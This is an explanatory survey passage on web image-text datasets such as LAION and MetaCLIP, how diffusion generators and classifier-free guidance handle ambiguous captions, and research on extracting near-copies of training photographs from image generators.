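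LAION skipped links that it had already processed, but this does not catch a picture that several websites host at different addresses. Webster and colleagues estimated how many such copies the English pairs contain. They compressed the pictures' CLIP embeddings to make the search fast, which introduced small errors, so that even a picture compared with its own compressed embedding had a distance above zero. They then treated picture y as a copy of picture x if

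|d(x, x) − d(x, y)| / d(x, x) < 0.01,

where d(x, y) is the distance from x to the compressed embedding of y. In other words, the copy had to be almost exactly as far away as the picture's own compressed version.

Three versions of this search found between 625 million and 682 million duplicates, which Webster and colleagues round to about 700 million, or roughly a third of the dataset. They checked a sample of the matches using uncompressed CLIP embeddings, without human review, and confirmed about 91%. They expected the method to miss some copies. At least one picture had more than 5,000 duplicates.

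*Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models* (2023) also found heavy repetition, using a different method. It compared 8 million LAION pictures using a model built to detect copies. It looked only for groups of at least 250 nearly identical pictures and found about 50, with some 45,000 pictures in total.

Repeated captions are different from repeated images, although people often call both "duplicates". Elazar and colleagues report that about half of LAION's English entries are duplicates, but they compared only the text. They found 342 million groups of entries with exactly the same caption, containing 1.25 billion entries in total. The images in a group may be identical or unrelated.

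The LAION-400M sample gave a much lower figure, with only 5.82% of entries sharing a caption, but this does not contradict the higher one. One reason for the difference is that the researchers drew only 20 million pairs, 5% of the dataset. If a caption occurs exactly twice in LAION-400M, the chance that both entries are in the sample is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. The researchers also removed duplicates before drawing their final set.

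| What repeats | Where | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| The picture | LAION-5B's English pairs | About 700 million duplicates |
| The caption | LAION-5B's English pairs | 1.25 billion entries in 342 million groups |
| The caption | A sample of LAION-400M | About 1 million entries, or 5.82% |

In *VL-Dedup*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that these cases need different treatment. Their test collection shows how one caption can group unrelated photographs. A photograph of people playing frisbee had another picture's caption, which described a giraffe and a zebra. Duplicate-detection software linked this entry to a correctly captioned frisbee photograph because the pictures matched, and to a photograph of the giraffe because the captions matched. More links like these joined 33,362 entries into a single group.

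Removing copies can also remove context. Suppose a photo agency publishes the platform photograph as "Evacuee boarding one of the last trains", while the newspaper's copy has only its seven words of alt text. A program that keeps one copy might delete the better caption. Liu and colleagues examined 50 groups of matching pictures, where keeping one entry per group would delete 187 others. Between 70 and 141 of these deletions would have lost a fact that no remaining caption contained. The range is wide because two AI models judged the deletions, and the researchers counted their verdicts both strictly and leniently. The pictures came from MS-COCO and a collection of product photographs, so the rate for web captions may differ.

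### Rebuilding ImageNet from captions

Shirali and Hardt tried to rebuild ImageNet from LAION-400M to test what happens when images are selected using only their captions, without anyone looking at them. They called the result LAIONet.

ImageNet's standard version has 1,000 categories, each tied to a WordNet entry with one or more names and a short definition. Shirali and Hardt first looked for captions that contained one of the names, and found 21 million among LAION's 400 million pairs. To check the meaning, they then used CLIP to embed each caption and, as a single text, the category's name and definition. They kept a pair if the cosine similarity of the two embeddings was at least 0.82. This was the strictest cut-off that still kept most categories, and it favored the animal over the brand in the "puma" example.

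LAIONet also excludes pairs that fitted several categories and pictures tagged as unsafe. A last check removed pictures with the category's name written in them, about 1.1% of the total. The final dataset has 822,000 images in 915 categories.

To measure how alike the pictures in a category were, Shirali and Hardt compared them two at a time using their CLIP embeddings. For a category with n pictures, the average is

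s = [2 / (n(n − 1))] × Σ cos(uᵢ, uⱼ),

where u₁ to uₙ are the embeddings and the sum covers each pair of pictures once. As an invented example, three studio photographs of suitcases might have similarities of 0.90, 0.88 and 0.86, which average 0.88. A studio photograph, the platform photograph and a snapshot of a car boot might have 0.60, 0.55 and 0.50, which average 0.55.

In almost two-thirds of the categories, LAIONet's pictures were significantly less alike than ImageNet's. Models trained on ImageNet also did worse on LAIONet, by 5 to 12 percentage points, and did worst in the categories where LAIONet was more varied. CLIP's accuracy differed by only 2% between the two datasets, so LAIONet's pictures were not simply harder to recognise. Shirali and Hardt caution that CLIP may have had an advantage because they had also used it to select the captions. The main results held when they repeated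 the selection with a text-only language model.

### Why text selection leaves more variety

Shirali and Hardt explain the difference with a causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects. A category influences what a picture shows and what its text contains. In LAIONet, only the text has an arrow to the decision to select a pair. If two pictures have the same caption, the selection treats them alike, however odd one of them looks. In symbols, with X for the picture, T for its text and S = 1 for a selected pair,

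p(X | T, S = 1) = p(X | T).

Once you know the text of an image-text pair, learning that the pair was included in LAIONet adds no information about the image. Shirali and Hardt call the text an information bottleneck.

ImageNet's diagram has an extra arrow from the picture to the decision to include it, because paid workers looked at each candidate found through image searches and voted on whether it belonged. A worker who expects a suitcase to stand upright in the middle of the frame may reject one that is half hidden behind a passenger. Over thousands of votes, this would favor typical pictures.

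Three further tests support the diagram. ImageNetV2, a later set of test images, has versions that differ in how many workers accepted each picture. The average was 93% in the strictest version and 73% in the loosest, which was more varied and more like LAIONet. Another test used the original Flickr text of about a third of ImageNet's training pictures. Some of these texts fitted many other categories better than the picture's own, so text alone could hardly explain why the picture was put there. Shirali and Hardt also searched LAION for the captions closest to these Flickr texts. In almost 70% of categories, the pictures they found were more varied than ImageNet's.

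The diagram fits the step from LAION-400M to LAIONet, apart from the minor checks for unsafe pictures and printed names. It does not fit the earlier step from the web to LAION-400M, where the picture affected the selection because LAION removed pairs with a CLIP score below about 0.3. LAIONet shows how much variety remained after this filtering, and the unfiltered web may have had more.

### When variety becomes confusion

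Shirali and Hardt consider this variety an advantage. They see ImageNet's pictures as stereotypical and too simple, and advise anyone who wants a diverse dataset to select images by a short description instead of by the full picture. The advice makes sense for an object like a suitcase. A model trained only on studio photographs may fail to recognise the suitcase on the platform, and it doesn't matter for this purpose that the woman is fleeing.

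But LAIONet has this useful variety partly because Shirali and Hardt first removed most of the pairs in which the name meant something else. Only about 4% of the 21 million pairs that matched a name reached the final set. Many of the rejected pairs probably showed the right thing but had captions that were too short or fitted two categories. Others used the name in a different sense, as with the "puma" shoes. LAION-400M has no such check on meaning, so a generator trained on it has both the animals and the shoes in its training data.

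The similarity measure does not distinguish variety from confusion. A category with cougars in snow, in zoos and in trees would have a low average similarity, and so would one with cougars and running shoes. A category is varied rather than confused if its word refers to the same thing in each picture.

A viewer can usually check whether "suitcase" fits a photograph by pointing at the suitcase. "Hero" and "brave" are harder to check because they express somebody's judgement. If one caption writer calls a firefighter a hero and another calls a Nazi soldier a hero, they agree on what the word means but disagree about who deserves it, so a dictionary definition could not sort their pictures. LAIONet uses ImageNet's categories, which are mostly animals and objects, so its results provide little evidence about such words.

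"Archive" can correctly describe how an institution keeps both a war photograph and a television still, without indicating what either one shows. This mixture is useful to a librarian who wants examples of archive material, but confusing if someone takes the word as a description of what is in the picture. Counting captions cannot show how an image generator handles several meanings at once, because that depends on the model.

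### Keywords as a unit of collection

Searching LAION or training a model on it brings together pictures whose text shares a word. OpenAI used words at an earlier stage, to gather the data for CLIP. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes a search for image-text pairs whose text included one of 500,000 queries, with up to 20,000 pairs taken for each query.

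The list started with every word that occurs at least 100 times in English Wikipedia. OpenAI added the titles of frequently searched Wikipedia articles, any WordNet entries still missing, and pairs of words with high pointwise mutual information. This is a measure of how much more often two words occur together than chance would predict:

PMI(x, y) = log [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))].

"Hong Kong" would score high because "Kong" rarely appears without "Hong". "Of the" is far more common but would score low, since both words appear everywhere.

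OpenAI did not publish the list. Xu, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying CLIP Data*, rebuilt it at Meta from this description and called their version of the method MetaCLIP. They had to guess some thresholds, and they used Wikipedia page views from 26 random days because they could not find search figures for the articles.

| Source of the entries | Number in MetaCLIP's list |
|---|---|
| Single words from English Wikipedia | 251,465 |
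| Word pairs from English Wikipedia | 100,646 |
| WordNet entries | 86,654 |
| Titles of Wikipedia articles | 61,235 |

Xu and colleagues then searched English texts from Common Crawl for these entries. About half of the image-text pairs matched at least one, which left a pool of 1.6 billion pairs. A text matched 3.5 entries on average, but the matches were spread very unevenly across entries. About 114,000 entries had no matches, while about 16,000 had more than 20,000 each and together accounted for around 95% of the total. "Photo" alone had 54 million, some from captions as uninformative as "untitled photo".

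To balance the collection, Xu and colleagues gave each entry a chance of selecting any pair that matched it. For an entry with n matches and a limit of t = 20,000, the chance is

p = min(1, t/n).

A rare entry therefore keeps all its pairs, and a common one keeps about 20,000. A pair enters the dataset if at least one of its entries keeps it. The table applies this to the platform photograph, using real counts for "photo", "with" and "at" and invented counts for the other entries.

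| Entry | Matches | Chance of selecting the pair |
|---|---|---|
| with | 67 million | 0.03% |
| photo | 54 million | 0.04% |
| at | 38 million | 0.05% |
| woman | 10 million | 0.2% |
| station | 1 million | 2% |
| archive | 400,000 | 5% |
| suitcase | 200,000 | 10% |

The chance that at least one entry selects the photograph is 1 minus the product of the chances that each one does not, or about 16%. Most of this comes from "suitcase" and "archive". Xu and colleagues write that only 20,000 texts with "photo" remain after balancing, but the true number is probably much higher, because a caption containing "photo" can also be selected through a rarer word, as in this example.

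Balancing made the data better for training because common words no longer crowded out rarer ones. In a comparison using a small CLIP-type model, the full pool of 1.6 billion pairs gave 61.9% accuracy on ImageNet, the balanced 400 million gave 65.5%, and OpenAI's original data gave 63.4%.

The method collects pairs by keyword, so it treats each string of letters as one concept. If 95% of the captions containing "puma" referred to the brand, so would about 19,000 of a random sample of 20,000. The 20,000 limit keeps "puma" from outweighing other words, but it doesn't balance the word's different senses. The method also doesn't record whether a keyword matched a pair's subject or only a stray word in its caption.

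Media scholars Munn and Badri (2025) read through MetaCLIP's list to see what it treats as a concept. In *Culture machine*, they report about 4,000 event entries that begin with a year, many of them about sport or violence. When the list is sorted alphabetically, "2002 Bali bombings", a terrorist attack, is a few lines from "2002 in film", and both have the same limit. More than 300 entries contain the word "history", but only one of these also contains "war", the *History of the Peloponnesian War*.

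They also report that nearly two-thirds of the entries are in English, based on software that guessed the language of the first 100,000. The figure is rough because the first entries in an alphabetical list are not a random sample, and a single word or name is often not enough to identify a language.

LAION had no query list and no limit on common words. OpenAI's query list still indirectly affected LAION-5B, because LAION filtered its image-text pairs using scores from CLIP, which had learned from pictures gathered with that list. Xu and colleagues describe this kind of filtering as distilling information from CLIP's private data.

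*DINOv2 Meets Text* tried to correct the weakness of selecting by text alone. It balanced the captions with MetaCLIP's method, grouped the pictures into clusters by appearance, and sampled across the clusters. This could separate the puma shoes from the animals, or a studio photograph of a suitcase from one of a crowded platform. It would help less in distinguishing the evacuation photograph from a still from a film about an evacuation, because the two may look almost the same.

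## How does an image generator use a word with mixed pictures behind it?

Suppose that, among the pictures with "archive" in their captions in a generator's training data, 60% show shelves of documents, 25% are war photographs and 15% are television stills. These figures are invented, but the mixture resembles the search results for "archives" in *The Hypothetical Image*. When someone types "archive", the generator might produce one kind of picture at a time or blend all three, depending on what the model learned in training and the settings people run it with.

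### How a caption enters training

Stable Diffusion works on a compressed version of each picture, which takes much less computing power than working on pixels, according to *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021). During training, a program repeats four steps:

1. It takes a compressed picture x₀ and its caption c from the dataset.
2. It picks a noise level t, draws random noise ε and mixes the two: xₜ = αₜx₀ + σₜε. At the lowest level αₜ is 1 and the picture is intact. At the highest it is 0 and only noise remains.
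3. It feeds xₜ, t and c to the model, which outputs an estimate of the noise, ε_θ(xₜ, t, c).
4. It measures the error and adjusts the model's internal numbers, θ, to reduce it.

The error, or loss, is the average squared difference between the true noise and the estimate:

L = E ‖ε − ε_θ(xₜ, t, c)‖².

E stands for the average over all pictures, noise levels and draws of noise. *Diffusion Models in Medical Image Inpainting* (2026) describes this as the standard formulation.

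The caption reaches the model through cross-attention layers. A text encoder, which in Stable Diffusion's first version is part of CLIP, turns the caption into embeddings, one for each word or part of a word. The layers consist of many "heads" that work in parallel. Park, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Attention Head Position Patterns Can Align with Human Visual Concepts*, give the calculation for one head:

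output = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V.

Q contains a list of numbers computed from each area of the noisy picture, while K and V contain lists computed from the caption's embeddings. The lists have length d. Softmax turns the match scores between Q and K into weights that add up to 1, so each area of the picture gets its own weighted mixture of information from the words.

### Why a perfect model would not average the pictures

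An estimate of the noise is also an estimate of the picture, because subtracting the noise from the noisy picture xₜ leaves the original. If xₜ could have come from several originals, the best estimate under squared error is their average, weighted by how probable each one is. This average changes as the noise falls.

Pictures with a single pixel are enough to show the effect. Suppose the pixel is white (+1) in 60% of the pictures behind a word and black (−1) in the other 40%. If the noisy pixel has the value x, the probability that the original was white is

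p = 0.6eᵏ / (0.6eᵏ + 0.4e⁻ᵏ), where k = αₜx / σₜ²,

and the best estimate of the original is 2p − 1. The table follows two runs of the generator, with invented noisy values.

| Stage | αₜ | σₜ | Run A: noisy value | Run A: best estimate | Run B: noisy value | Run B: best estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1 | Any | 0.20 | Any | 0.20 |
| Middle | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.59 | −0.5 | −0.26 |
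| Late | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.96 | −0.8 | −0.92 |

At the start, the best estimate is a grey that appears in none of the training pictures. As the noise falls, the estimate in each run moves towards white or black. *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) states the general result that generating with the exact model for a caption reproduces the distribution of pictures with that caption.

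For "archive", 100 runs of a perfect model would therefore produce about 60 pictures of shelves, 25 war photographs and 15 television stills. If the software adds no further noise, the starting noise alone determines which kind a run produces. Real models only approximate this. A model that fitted a finite dataset perfectly would just return copies of its training pictures.

In *Exploring the Datasets*, Salvaggio imagines a dataset of eight pictures, seven of blonde women and one of a Black man, and says the model will not predict the man's appearance. A model that matched the dataset's proportions perfectly would produce a picture like his in one run out of eight. But someone who generated four pictures would have a 59% chance (7/8 to the fourth power) of seeing none like it, so Salvaggio's description would often match what users see.

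### The comparison with Galton's portraits

In the 1870s, Francis Galton began making composite portraits by exposing several faces on one photographic plate, with the eyes aligned. Features the faces shared stood out, and the rest blurred. Schröter (2023) notes in *The AI Image, the Dream, and the Statistical Unconscious* that Sigmund Freud compared the merged faces in dreams to these portraits.

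Writers now often compare a generated image to a composite or an average. In a lecture, Salvaggio calls Stable Diffusion's picture of a typical American "a composite of all images associated with this phrase". *An Incredibly Average Face* says that a generated cat can be described as an average of all the cats in the training data.

A generator's pictures are usually sharp and vary with the starting noise, whereas a Galton composite contains every face on the plate and is always the same for the same portraits. Compositing therefore doesn't explain how a generator makes a picture. In *The Latent Gaze*, Ding did make composites with a generator, by producing thousands of portraits for labels such as "an immigrant" and taking the median value of each pixel, but this was a separate step after the generator had finished.

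A generator calculates something like a Galton composite at the very start of a run. For "archive", this first estimate would be a murky overlay of shelves, soldiers and actors, which the later steps replace.

The comparison with Galton also applies to labelling, regardless of how the pixels combine. Galton sorted people under labels such as "criminal" and treated the composite face as evidence of a type. Salvaggio warns that a prompt such as "criminal" or "professor" likewise draws on pictures that somebody has already labelled, and that the results can reinforce stereotypes.

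The artist Hito Steyerl writes more loosely about averages in *Mean Images*, saying that generated pictures "represent the norm by signalling the mean". The phrase could refer to which pictures are likely rather than to a blend of pixels. According to *An Incredibly Average Face*, Steyerl also argues that these pictures tend to show extremes, such as anorexic body ideals. Neither an average nor a faithful sample should show these extremes, but a common setting in image generators might produce them.

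### How guidance changes the shares

Nearly all large diffusion systems use classifier-free guidance, a method that makes pictures fit the prompt more closely. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022), which introduced it, describes randomly removing some captions during training, so that one model learns to estimate noise both with and without a caption. At each step of generation, the software then combines the two estimates. White and Cotterell (2022), in *Schrödinger's Bat*, write the formula as

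ε̂ = ε_θ(xₜ, t, ∅) + γ[ε_θ(xₜ, t, c) − ε_θ(xₜ, t, ∅)],

where ∅ means no caption. With γ = 1, this is the ordinary estimate for the caption. A larger γ exaggerates whatever difference the caption makes. Park and colleagues used 7.5 in their experiments with Stable Diffusion.

Ideally, guidance would produce pictures with a probability proportional to

p(x | c)^γ × p(x)^(1 − γ).

By Bayes' rule, this is proportional to

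p(x | c) × p(c | x)^w, where w = γ − 1.

The last factor, p(c | x), is the probability of recovering the caption from the picture alone. Suppose this is 0.9 for shelves of documents, since most people would think of "archive", and 0.3 for war photographs and television stills, which could have many other captions. With a guidance strength of w = 2, the three kinds have these weights:

- shelves: 0.60 × 0.9² = 0.486
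- war photographs: 0.25 × 0.3² = 0.0225
- television stills: 0.15 × 0.3² = 0.0135

Dividing each by the total, 0.522, gives the new shares. The table adds other strengths.

| w | γ | Shelves | War photographs | Television stills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 60% | 25% | 15% |
| 1 | 2 | 82% | 11% | 7% |
| 2 | 3 | 93% | 4% | 3% |
| 6.5 | 7.5 | 99.95% | 0.03% | 0.02% |

Guidance favors pictures that suggest the word, even if they aren't the most common ones. If shelves made up 15% of the pictures and television stills 60%, a guidance strength of 2 would still raise the share of shelves to 61%.

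Guidance can hide a mixture that exists in both the training data and what the model learned. A user who sees only shelves for "archive" therefore cannot conclude that the training data has no war photographs under that word.

### How real guided sampling differs

The percentages in the table are idealised. The software applies the guidance formula separately at each noise level, which does not produce the ideal distribution. *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector* (2024) gives an example with two equal, widely separated clusters of data and a caption that selects one of them. Ideal guidance would leave that cluster almost unchanged, but the two clusters overlap at high noise levels, and guided sampling produced a distribution with a different shape. *What does guidance do?* (2024) proves that guided sampling can fail to produce the ideal distribution.

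In *Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models*, Jin, Shi and Gu (2025) found that when a caption covers several kinds of picture, the effect of guidance depends on the stage of the run. Early on, when noise hides most differences, guidance pulls the run towards the weighted average of all kinds. For "archive", this average would be closest to the pictures of shelves, because they are the largest group. In the middle of the run, the kinds separate. The rarer ones remain possible, but fewer runs are still close enough to reach them. Late in the run, guidance makes pictures of the same kind more alike.

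Jin and colleagues tested this with the prompt "A view of a bathroom that is clean". Strong guidance, throughout the run or only early in it, gave mostly large windows and cool colours, while weak early guidance gave more varied rooms. They then tried making the guidance weak at first, strong in the middle and weak at the end. With an average strength of γ = 9 and ten steps, this schedule raised a diversity score from 1.08 to 1.22 and improved an automatic estimate of how much people would like the pictures.

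Pfrommer and colleagues found that guidance also pulls pictures towards a kind of prototype, which is the picture the model would produce if the starting noise were zero everywhere. They chose prompts whose unguided pictures split almost evenly between two options, such as a subject facing left or right, and generated 512 pictures at each guidance strength with FLUX-Klein-9B, a recent generator. As guidance increased, the prototype's option took a larger share. The ideal formula would probably leave such a split nearly even, since the direction a subject faces is only weakly related to the caption. Some variety remained even at high strengths, as their theory predicts.

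Their theory also predicts that guidance exaggerates the features that distinguish one kind of picture from the rest. This might explain the extremes that Steyerl describes, although Pfrommer and colleagues did not test images of bodies. Both theories greatly simplify by treating all uncaptioned pictures as a single bell-shaped cloud, but the experiments with real generators support their main predictions.

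### Why blends still occur

Generators sometimes combine several meanings of a word in one picture instead of settling on one. For *DALLE-2 is Seeing Double*, Rassin, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2022) wrote 17 prompts with ambiguous words and generated 12 pictures for each with OpenAI's DALL-E 2. "A bat is flying over a baseball stadium" usually gave both the animal and a baseball bat. They call this homonym duplication and report it in 80.3% of 216 images. Their table lists only 204 images, but 164 of these are doubled, which is almost the same rate.

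The rate is weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary use, because Rassin and colleagues chose the prompts to produce this effect. Only "bass" and "date" produced both meanings on their own. Most of the other words needed context that favored the less usual meaning without ruling out the usual one. For example, "a fan at a hot sports event" produced both a supporter and a cooling fan in all 12 pictures. When the researchers wrote "fruit bat" instead of "bat", they got only the animal.

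An unwanted meaning could appear even when the prompt didn't contain the ambiguous word. The prompt "a tall, long-legged, long-necked bird and a construction site" produced both kinds of crane, the bird and the machine, while "a bird and a construction site" did not. Rassin and colleagues suggest that the model first maps the description to a concept and then draws everything linked to that concept.

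White and Cotterell propose that CLIP's embedding of an ambiguous word is a sum of the word's meanings. A diffusion model uses the embedding of "bat" to estimate noise across a whole picture, and no step forces a choice between the animal and the stick. A program that translates "bat" into French does have to choose, because it must output one French word.

The researchers tested the idea on Stable Diffusion because DALL-E 2's internal workings are not public. They averaged the CLIP embeddings of two separate prompts, such as "dog" and "lake", and generated pictures from the average. Both things appeared in 41.5% of the pictures, only one in 55.2%, and neither in 3.3%. These figures cover only pairs that the researchers had already seen combine. "Cat" and "dog" produced a hybrid animal instead.

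In a second experiment, they looked for the separate meanings inside one word's embedding. They compared the embedding of "bat" in ambiguous phrases, such as "a bat in a box", with its embedding in clear ones, such as "a vampire bat in a cave" and "a baseball bat in a locker", to get an approximate direction for each meaning. Removing one direction and strengthening the other shifted the pictures towards the chosen meaning. The directions came from a few handwritten sentences, but the edits would probably not have worked if the embedding had contained only one meaning.

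Similar shapes can also merge. Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Stable Diffusion is Unstable*, asked for a silver salmon and a feather, and got a feather with the outline of a salmon. They got much the same result when they started a run with "salmon" and switched to "feather" after a few steps. Switching from "salmon" to "magician" produced nothing like a magician, apparently because the outlines differ too much.

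The platform photograph and the luggage advertisement could merge in this way, since both show a woman standing with a suitcase. A generated picture might combine clothes from one with lighting from the other without anyone noticing. The homonym experiments do not test this, because they concern words with separate dictionary meanings, whereas a war photograph and a television still can both be "archive" pictures in the same sense.

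### One subject in several forms

In 2021, Gabriel Goh and colleagues reported that some units inside CLIP, called multimodal neurons, respond to photographs of a subject, drawings of it and its written name. Such a neuron can respond to both a press photograph and a cartoon of the same person. CLIP could still distinguish the two images if other units respond to the difference between a photograph and a drawing.

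These units are in the part of CLIP that processes pictures. Stable Diffusion uses the part that processes text, so the finding does not directly apply to it. The finding may matter more for DALL-E 2, which first predicts a CLIP picture embedding from the prompt and then generates a picture from that embedding, as White and Cotterell describe.

Park and colleagues looked for similar features inside the generator itself. While generating 2,100 pictures with the first version of Stable Diffusion, they recorded which of 34 visual concepts, such as animals or materials, each of its 128 cross-attention heads matched best. To check the matches, they weakened heads one after another. In a picture of a copper object, the look of copper disappeared once they had weakened the 11 heads most relevant to materials. When they started with the least relevant heads, it lasted until they had weakened 71.

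Adjusting the same heads also reduced errors with ambiguous words. Stable Diffusion often used the wrong meaning of "lavender" when the prompt clearly meant the colour, or of "Apple" when it meant a device. Strengthening the heads for the intended concept and weakening those for the unintended one reduced the error rate from 63.0% to 15.9%. Somebody must specify the intended concept for the method to work. It could separate war photographs from television stills only if some heads respond to that difference.

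### Newer generators and rewritten prompts

In *Un-Doubling Diffusion*, Kaskov, Petrova and colleagues (2025) measured how often a picture shows two or more meanings of an ambiguous word when the prompts aren't chosen to provoke this duplication. They used each of 171 ambiguous words alone as a prompt and generated 50 pictures per word with each of 11 diffusion models. Paid annotators marked which meanings they saw. The share of pictures with two or more meanings ranged from 2.9% for CogView 4 to 7.0% for Playground 2.5.

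These rates are far below the 80% for DALL-E 2, but much of the gap comes from differences in the prompts. "Crane" alone gave two meanings in 2.5% of Kaskov and colleagues' pictures, while Rassin and colleagues' prompt about a crane with a heavy load and fish in the background gave two meanings every time. The rates also varied widely between words. "Heel" showed two meanings in 59.5% of pictures and "plant" in none.

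Most pictures showed exactly one meaning, as the theory of diffusion models predicts, but some meanings dominated. Of the pictures generated for "stitch", 63.6% showed the cartoon character of that name and 18.0% showed sewing. None of the pictures for "bat" showed a baseball bat, although 38.5% included Batman. Kaskov and colleagues did not count how often each meaning occurs in the training data, so it is unclear how much of this imbalance comes from the data and how much from guidance.

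Many newer generators use a language model to encode the prompt, but the results give little sign that this settles a word's meaning better than CLIP does. PixArt Alpha, which uses the language model T5 instead of CLIP, showed two meanings in 5.5% of its pictures. Across the 11 models, duplication did not correlate with the size of the text encoder. The superposition that White and Cotterell found in CLIP therefore cannot fully explain the duplication. A one-word prompt also gives a language model no context to work with.

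Another remedy is to have a language model rewrite the prompt. Kaskov and colleagues used one to expand each word into a sentence or two, then generated new pictures with PixArt Alpha. Annotators found that duplication fell only slightly, from 5.5% to 5.0%. A vision-language model rated the same pictures and showed a larger drop, from 9.6% to 5.7%, but its ratings agreed only weakly with people's. Rewriting may have increased duplication for some words. "Spring" showed two meanings in 80% of the pictures from rewritten prompts, compared with 16.2% for the plain word across all 11 models.

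When the language model rewrites a prompt, it also chooses a meaning for the user. It expanded "bass" into a scene with a fish leaping from a lake at sunrise, which is unambiguous but wrong for someone who wanted a guitar. Similarly, "archive" might become a request for shelves before the image generator starts. Users may not know that their prompt has been changed. In a lecture, Salvaggio calls hidden changes to a prompt "shadow prompting" and says the practice has become more common. He gives the example of DALL-E 2, which inserted more diverse descriptions of people into prompts.

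Rewriting worked better when the user's original words had only one meaning. The Russian word "свидание" means a romantic meeting, but its English translation, "date", can also mean a fruit. Kaskov and colleagues translated 37 such unambiguous Russian prompts into English and generated pictures from the translations. Half of the pictures showed the wrong meaning. When a language model expanded the Russian prompts before translation, the share fell to 22%.

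## Can a generated image be traced to its training photographs?

Salvaggio's search for "archives" found photographs in LAION-5B that resemble parts of a Midjourney picture, which makes them possible sources. But a photograph in a dataset may have little effect on a model, and even one that affects the model may make no difference to a particular picture. The table lists the evidence each claim would need for the platform photograph.

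| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The photograph was in the training data | An entry in the dataset, and a sign that the developer downloaded and used it |
| It affected the model | A measurable difference from a model trained without it |
| It affected this generated picture | A visible change when a model trained without it repeats the picture from the same prompt and starting noise |

An entry in LAION does not prove that a developer used the photograph, because links stop working and developers filter the data further. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues recovered 90.7% of LAION-400M's image-text pairs when they collected the images in September 2022 (*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, 2025).

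Almost every picture used in training slightly changes the model's internal numbers, but the change is hard to detect. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (Carlini, Hayes, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) describes a test that works because a model usually estimates the noise added to a picture more accurately if it has trained on that picture. The researchers trained 16 small models, each on a random half of CIFAR-10's 50,000 tiny training pictures. By comparing a picture's error in models that had and had not trained on it, they could identify 71% of a model's training pictures while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. This is hard to repeat with a large generator, because training even one costs millions of dollars.

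Visual resemblance cannot settle whether a photograph affected a particular output. A generated woman with a suitcase may look like the woman on the platform because thousands of training pictures show something similar. If y is the picture that a model θ generates from noise ε and prompt c, the comparison is between

y = G(θ, ε, c) and y′ = G(θ₋ₓ, ε, c),

where θ₋ₓ is the model trained without photograph x. If y and y′ look the same, the generator did not need x to make the picture, however similar the two are.

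### Near-copies of training pictures

If a generated picture reproduces a photograph almost exactly, that is strong evidence that the photograph influenced it, even without retraining the model, because so many details are unlikely to match by chance. In *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?* (2022), Somepalli, Singla and colleagues looked for such copies in Stable Diffusion 1.4. They took the captions of 9,000 random pictures from a 12-million-picture subset of LAION, generated a picture from each caption and searched the subset for the closest match. About 170 of the generated pictures, or 1.88%, scored above 0.5 on a similarity scale where identical pictures score 1. The researchers saw a significant amount of copying above that threshold.

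Many of these pictures repeated only an object or a background. When a prompt contained "Canvas Wall Art Print", for example, the same sofa appeared about 20% of the time. None of the generated pictures matched the photograph whose caption was used as the prompt, so a near-copy of the platform photograph might appear in response to another photograph's caption.

The 1.88% rate probably understates copying, because the 12 million pictures were less than 0.6% of the training data. But captions taken from LAION may trigger copies more often than ordinary prompts, since some of their phrases are closely tied to particular pictures.

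Nasr and colleagues used a stricter test. They chose the 350,000 most duplicated pictures in Stable Diffusion's training data and generated 500 pictures from each caption, 175 million in total. If at least 10 of the 500 were nearly identical despite different starting noise, they flagged the caption. They then compared the generated pictures with the training pictures using the distance

d(a, b) = √[Σ(aᵢ − bᵢ)² / n],

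where aᵢ and bᵢ are matching pixel values, scaled from 0 to 1, and n is the number of values. They found 94 pictures within a distance of 0.15 of a training picture, and 109 near-copies when they judged by eye. That is roughly one for every 3,200 to 3,700 captions, even among the most duplicated pictures.

Photographs of a recognisable person made up 58% of the copies. The prompt "Ann Graham Lotz" returned a nearly identical version of her Wikipedia portrait. A prompt for a photograph of Barack Obama produced a recognisable portrait, but its distance from every training picture was above 0.3. Although the model must have learned Obama's face from photographs, none of them stands out as the source.

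A small distance between a generated picture and a training picture can also be misleading. In a test on CIFAR-10, nearly all the matches within 0.05 were plain blue skies or green landscapes, which resemble many pictures equally well. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked whether the closest training picture was much closer than the next ones. They did not count one generated picture as a copy, although it was only 0.06 from its nearest match, because it was about as close to many other skies. They did count a picture that was 0.07 from its nearest match, since it was more than 0.2 from almost everything else.

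### Why duplicates matter

Most of the pictures that Nasr and colleagues extracted from Stable Diffusion had at least 100 near-duplicates in the training data. This partly reflects their choice to search among duplicated pictures, but Somepalli and colleagues found a similar pattern when they generated images from random captions. Training pictures that closely matched a generated image appeared 34.1 times on average in their subset, compared with 11.6 times for a random picture.

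Models can copy training pictures even without duplication. Somepalli and colleagues also trained models on only 300 or 3,000 celebrity portraits, and these models copied their training pictures even though the sets probably contained few duplicates. Google's Imagen reproduced 3 of the 500 most unusual pictures in its training data, each of which appeared there only once. The same search found no copies of 10,000 such pictures from Stable Diffusion's training data. Nasr and colleagues attribute the difference to Imagen's larger size, longer training and smaller dataset.

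Duplicates make a photograph easier to recognise in the output but harder to connect to a particular web page. If 100 websites host the platform photograph, a near-copy would reveal the photograph but not which of the 100 entries influenced the output. Removing any one entry would probably change very little.

### Later evidence of copying

Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, extracted training pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.0, DeepFloyd and Midjourney v4. Some were "template verbatims", which reproduce most of a training picture but vary part of it. These also appeared in systems whose developers had removed duplicates. Midjourney can therefore reproduce training pictures, but tracing Salvaggio's picture to a source would still require finding a training picture that matches it.

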